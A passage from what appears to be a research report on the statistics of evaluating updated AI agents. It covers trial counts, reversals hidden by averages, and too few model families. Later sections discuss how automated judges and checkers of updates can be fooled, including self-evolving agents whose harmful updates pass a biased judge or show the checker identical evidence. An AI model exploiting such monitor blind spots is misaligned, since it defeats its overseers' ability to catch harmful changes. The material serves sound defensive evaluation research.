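The smallest useful study would apply three kinds of update to three model families in three domains, giving 27 combinations. For each of the nine pairs of family and domain, the original agent also needs to be run at least twice without any update, to measure how much it disagrees with itself.

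For each kind of update, a second control would be a change that should have no effect. Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, and Takehi and colleagues attached a zoom tool that returned the original picture. For a prompt edit, the control could be an added irrelevant sentence. These controls separate the effect of an update's content from the effect of making that kind of update at all.

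The updates must also be comparable. One option is to choose updates with the same purpose. If the shop wants its agent to handle returns better, it could fine-tune the model on good examples, add an instruction, or attach a tool that looks up the returns policy. But the three may not work equally well, and an update that improves returns handling more may also change more of the agent's other behavior.

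Updates are hard to match by size because the obvious measures of size disagree. The disagreement rate is an unreliable guide to accuracy loss, because the relation between the two depends on the update. In Balachandran's experiments, corrupting 10% of the training labels caused a median disagreement of 0.51% and a median accuracy loss of 0.05 points, about a tenth as much, but when the rank of the weights was halved, nearly all of the changed decisions were for the worse. Divergence from the incumbent's probabilities is no better. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning changed only about 0.6 times as many decisions as supervised training at the same average divergence. The safest plan is probably to match updates by purpose and report several measures of size next to the results.

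Fraser and colleagues advise researchers to change only one variable at a time, and note that it is easy to change a second by accident. For example, if two training sets differ in size but the number of passes is the same, the model trained on the larger set also goes through more training steps. They add that a limited budget forces a choice between testing five models once, to see whether a result is general, and testing one model five times, to see whether it holds up when repeated. Using five random seeds for each of the nine fine-tuned combinations increases the design from 27 candidates to 63.

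### What the trials would cost

Suppose the shop wants to show that each of the 27 combinations fails on at most 1% of requests. A 95% bound takes 299 trials without a failure, so the total is

27 × 299 = 8,073

Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of error. For all 27 to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have only a 5%/27 chance of error, or about 0.19%. That takes 627 clean trials per combination, or 16,929 in total. Applying the same standard to the nine unchanged controls raises the totals to 10,764 trials for separate bounds and 23,580 for bounds that hold together.

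At the $5 to $15 per run that Bhardwaj assumes, the 27 combinations would cost $40,000 to $121,000 with separate bounds and $85,000 to $254,000 with joint bounds. These are minimums, because a single failure would require more trials. Even if every candidate failed on only 0.1% of requests, about seven of the 27 would show at least one failure in 299 trials.

Such bounds limit each failure rate but do not show whether the kinds of update differ. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 435 trials of each version, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting that this gap exists in one model family but not in another takes about 730 trials per combination, because the comparison includes noise from four measured rates instead of two. Testing 27 combinations would therefore take nearly 20,000 trials, before any allowance for testing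 many differences at once.

### An average that hides a reversal

Pooling the 27 results into one average per kind of update would be cheaper, but the average can conceal the most important finding. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) contains a real example. It varied the system prompt and the user's prompt separately and measured *recall*, the share of cases a model should flag that it does flag. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

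| System prompt | Neutral user prompt | Security-minded user prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% | +14.6 |
| Security-minded | 98.5% | 85.7% | −12.8 |
| Average | 75.7% | 76.6% | +0.9 |

The user's prompt has a large effect under both system prompts, but in opposite directions, so the average effect is small. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same reversal less evenly, with a gain of 26.0 points under one system prompt and a loss of 4.7 under the other.

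A new tool could likewise make one family safer and another less safe while the average over families stays the same. The shop runs one model from one family, so the average doesn't show how the tool affects its agent. It needs the result for its own combination or, if that isn't available, the worst result for any combination.

### Why three families are a small sample

The measured effect of a prompt edit can depend on which model families are tested. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, Claude made no forbidden tool call in 74% to 95% of runs, depending on the system prompt, a range of 21 points. GPT-5.2 made none in 16% to 73% of runs, a range of 57 points. The ranges for the other four models spanned 29 to 45 points. A study that tested three of the six models, chosen at random, would have a 50% chance of leaving out GPT-5.2 and so underestimating how much a prompt edit can change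 a model's behavior.

The formula for clean trials applies to families too. If an update proves harmless in three families out of three, and the three are a random sample, the share of all families in which it does harm could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

If a result holds in all eight model families in a random sample, it could still fail in up to 31% of families, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 families. Real samples are less informative than this, because researchers choose families that are easy to obtain, and the companies behind them train on overlapping data. Testing more sizes of Qwen doesn't add to the count, because they all belong to one family.

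Nor can more trials make up for too few families. Suppose the effect of an update varies between families with a standard deviation σ, the researchers test *F* families with *n* trials each, and a single trial has a standard deviation τ. The variance of the average effect is then

σ²/*F* + τ²/(*F* × *n*)

More trials shrink only the second term. If σ is 10 percentage points, the standard error with three families is at least 5.8 points, however large *n* is. A 95% interval for the average over all families would extend about 25 points either way, because the researchers also have to estimate σ from only three values. With eight families, it would extend about 8 points.

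Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same limit in real data on task success. They analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks, many of which used only two or three scaffolds. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models alone scored only 0.15 to 0.84 because another scaffold might reorder them. Even an unlimited number of further tasks would raise the model rankings' reliability by at most 0.097, so a larger gain would require more scaffolds. Likewise, finding out whether results carry across model families or domains requires testing more of them, and three domains is also a small sample.

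### A certificate used on the wrong kind of update

A method for checking updates, like an effect, may fail to carry over. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026) tested this directly on image classifiers in *Adapting Without Gradients*.

Their method, CASTER, helps a classifier with pictures unlike those it learned from, such as foggy or blurred ones. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and CASTER keeps a record of where each class of picture normally lies among them. When a new batch arrives, CASTER shifts these recorded positions to fit it and leaves the network itself unchanged. A certificate first checks whether the shift is plausible. It reverses the shift for the new pictures, measures how far the centre of each class lands from its recorded position, and calculates

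*r* = largest distance from a recorded position / smallest distance between two classes

A large *r* means the shift could confuse one class with another. CASTER uses the shift only if *r* is at most 0.8 and the batch contains enough usable examples. Otherwise, it uses the original classifier.

Khazem and Mohamed Serouis then applied the same certificate to Tent, an established method that adapts a classifier by adjusting some of the network's weights. They tested both methods on the same network and images, with 19 kinds of image damage at three strengths. The certificate accepted 91.0% of CASTER's updates and 4.3% of Tent's. Without the certificate, Tent raised accuracy by about 15 points from 71.5%. With it, the gain was 0.09 points, or 0.6% of the gain without it. A more permissive check accepted 46.3% of Tent's updates and kept 32.3% of the gain.

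The certificate refused most often in the conditions where Tent helped most, with a correlation of −0.86. No choice of threshold would fix this, because the certificate is computed only from the network as it was before the update, and Tent changes the network.

For agents, the experiment gives reason to be wary of checks that inspect an update without running the result. Srivastava's default table and a certified region of weights are both such checks, and the certified region does not cover a new prompt. Statistical tests that compare the decisions of two versions use the updated version's own decisions, so their limit on wrong approvals does not depend on how the developer made the update. The number of good updates they approve can still vary widely between kinds of update.

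The experiment used one network and one set of images and measured accuracy, so it does not show that safety certificates for agents fail when a developer applies them to another kind of update. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis acknowledge that their certificate is a diagnostic without a statistical guarantee. The certificate failed by blocking nearly all of Tent's updates, which reduced the rate of harm from Tent from 2.97% to 0.07%. A misapplied check on an agent might instead approve harmful updates, and the experiment does not show how likely that is.

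### When the judge's errors depend on the candidate

Even a fully crossed experiment can give the wrong answer if an automated judge scores it and the judge's errors differ between versions. Suppose the incumbent fails on 10% of requests and the candidate on 15%. If the judge misses a tenth of all failures, the measured rates are 9% and 13.5%, which understate the gap but keep the versions in the right order. If it misses a tenth of the incumbent's failures but half of the candidate's, the measured rates are 9% and 7.5%, so the worse version appears better.

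Different kinds of update could plausibly cause different errors. Fine-tuning on polite transcripts changes the tone of every reply, and a judge may rate a reply as safe because it is polite. A new tool moves some of the harm from the text into tool calls, which a judge that reads only replies will miss. A scaffold may change the answer format, and format changes altered scores in Gringras's experiments.

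*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes measuring the automated judge's bias separately for each candidate. The judge and a more trustworthy procedure both score a fresh sample. That procedure could be a program that checks the outcome, or people who don't know which version they are judging. The developer then subtracts an upper bound on the judge's bias from the candidate's apparent improvement.

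The paper tests the idea in a simulation with 3,000 series of ten candidates. On average, half of the candidates raise the true score by 0.25, and the rest are harmful and lower it by 0.10. An update needs an improvement of at least 0.05 to be approved. When the judge overrates candidates by 0.25, a harmful one appears to gain 0.15. Without the correction, the procedure approved at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. About three series would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the procedure failed in practically every series that had one. With the correction, it approved no harmful candidates. When the judge overrated candidates by only 0.10, the procedure approved no harmful candidates even without the correction, because they appeared to leave the score unchanged.

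The correction depends on measuring the judge's bias in a representative sample. In another run, the judge overrated candidates by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in that sample, and harmful candidates then passed in all 3,000 series. The correction also requires many cases. In the paper's planning example, a single test of the first candidate needs 84,564, four fifths of them to measure the bias. The formulas assume the worst case, so a real test might need fewer, but nobody has yet tried the procedure on a working agent.

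*DoppelVet* (2026) studies self-evolving agents whose updates can give the built-in checker identical evidence but lead to different safety outcomes. It constructs an alternative update that gives the checker the same evidence, runs both updates from the same starting state, and compares the outcomes. Over ten rounds of self-updating, this reduced the share of runs in which safety got worse at some point from 30.39% to 0.43%.

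*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) calculates a certificate for a judge, which is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on how often the judge misclassifies answers. A developer might hope to certify a judge once in this way and then use it for every update. The bound combines the judge's error rate on labelled examples with a penalty for the complexity of its fine-tuning, measured by the number of bits needed to write it down. In one setting, the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter judge took only 80 bits. Ordinary LoRA training took at least 800,000 bits on the largest benchmark and gave no useful bound, even with about 300,000 examples.

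The certificate applies only while the model that the judge monitors keeps the same weights, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of requests. Fine-tuning the agent or editing its prompt therefore invalidates the judge's certificate as well as the agent's own. The bounds on the judge's error rate are also loose for monitoring. With the most compact fine-tuning, they ranged from 17% to 23% on the largest benchmark for five judges from two families. If a judge with a 17% bound flags no answers, the true failure rate could still be 17%.

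To certify a failure rate of 1% with an automated judge, the shop would have to show that at most 1% of answers are failures that the judge misses. Without other evidence about the judge, people would have to check 299 answers and find them all harmless, as many as if the shop had used no judge. In the crossed design, they would have to check 299 for each of the 27 combinations.
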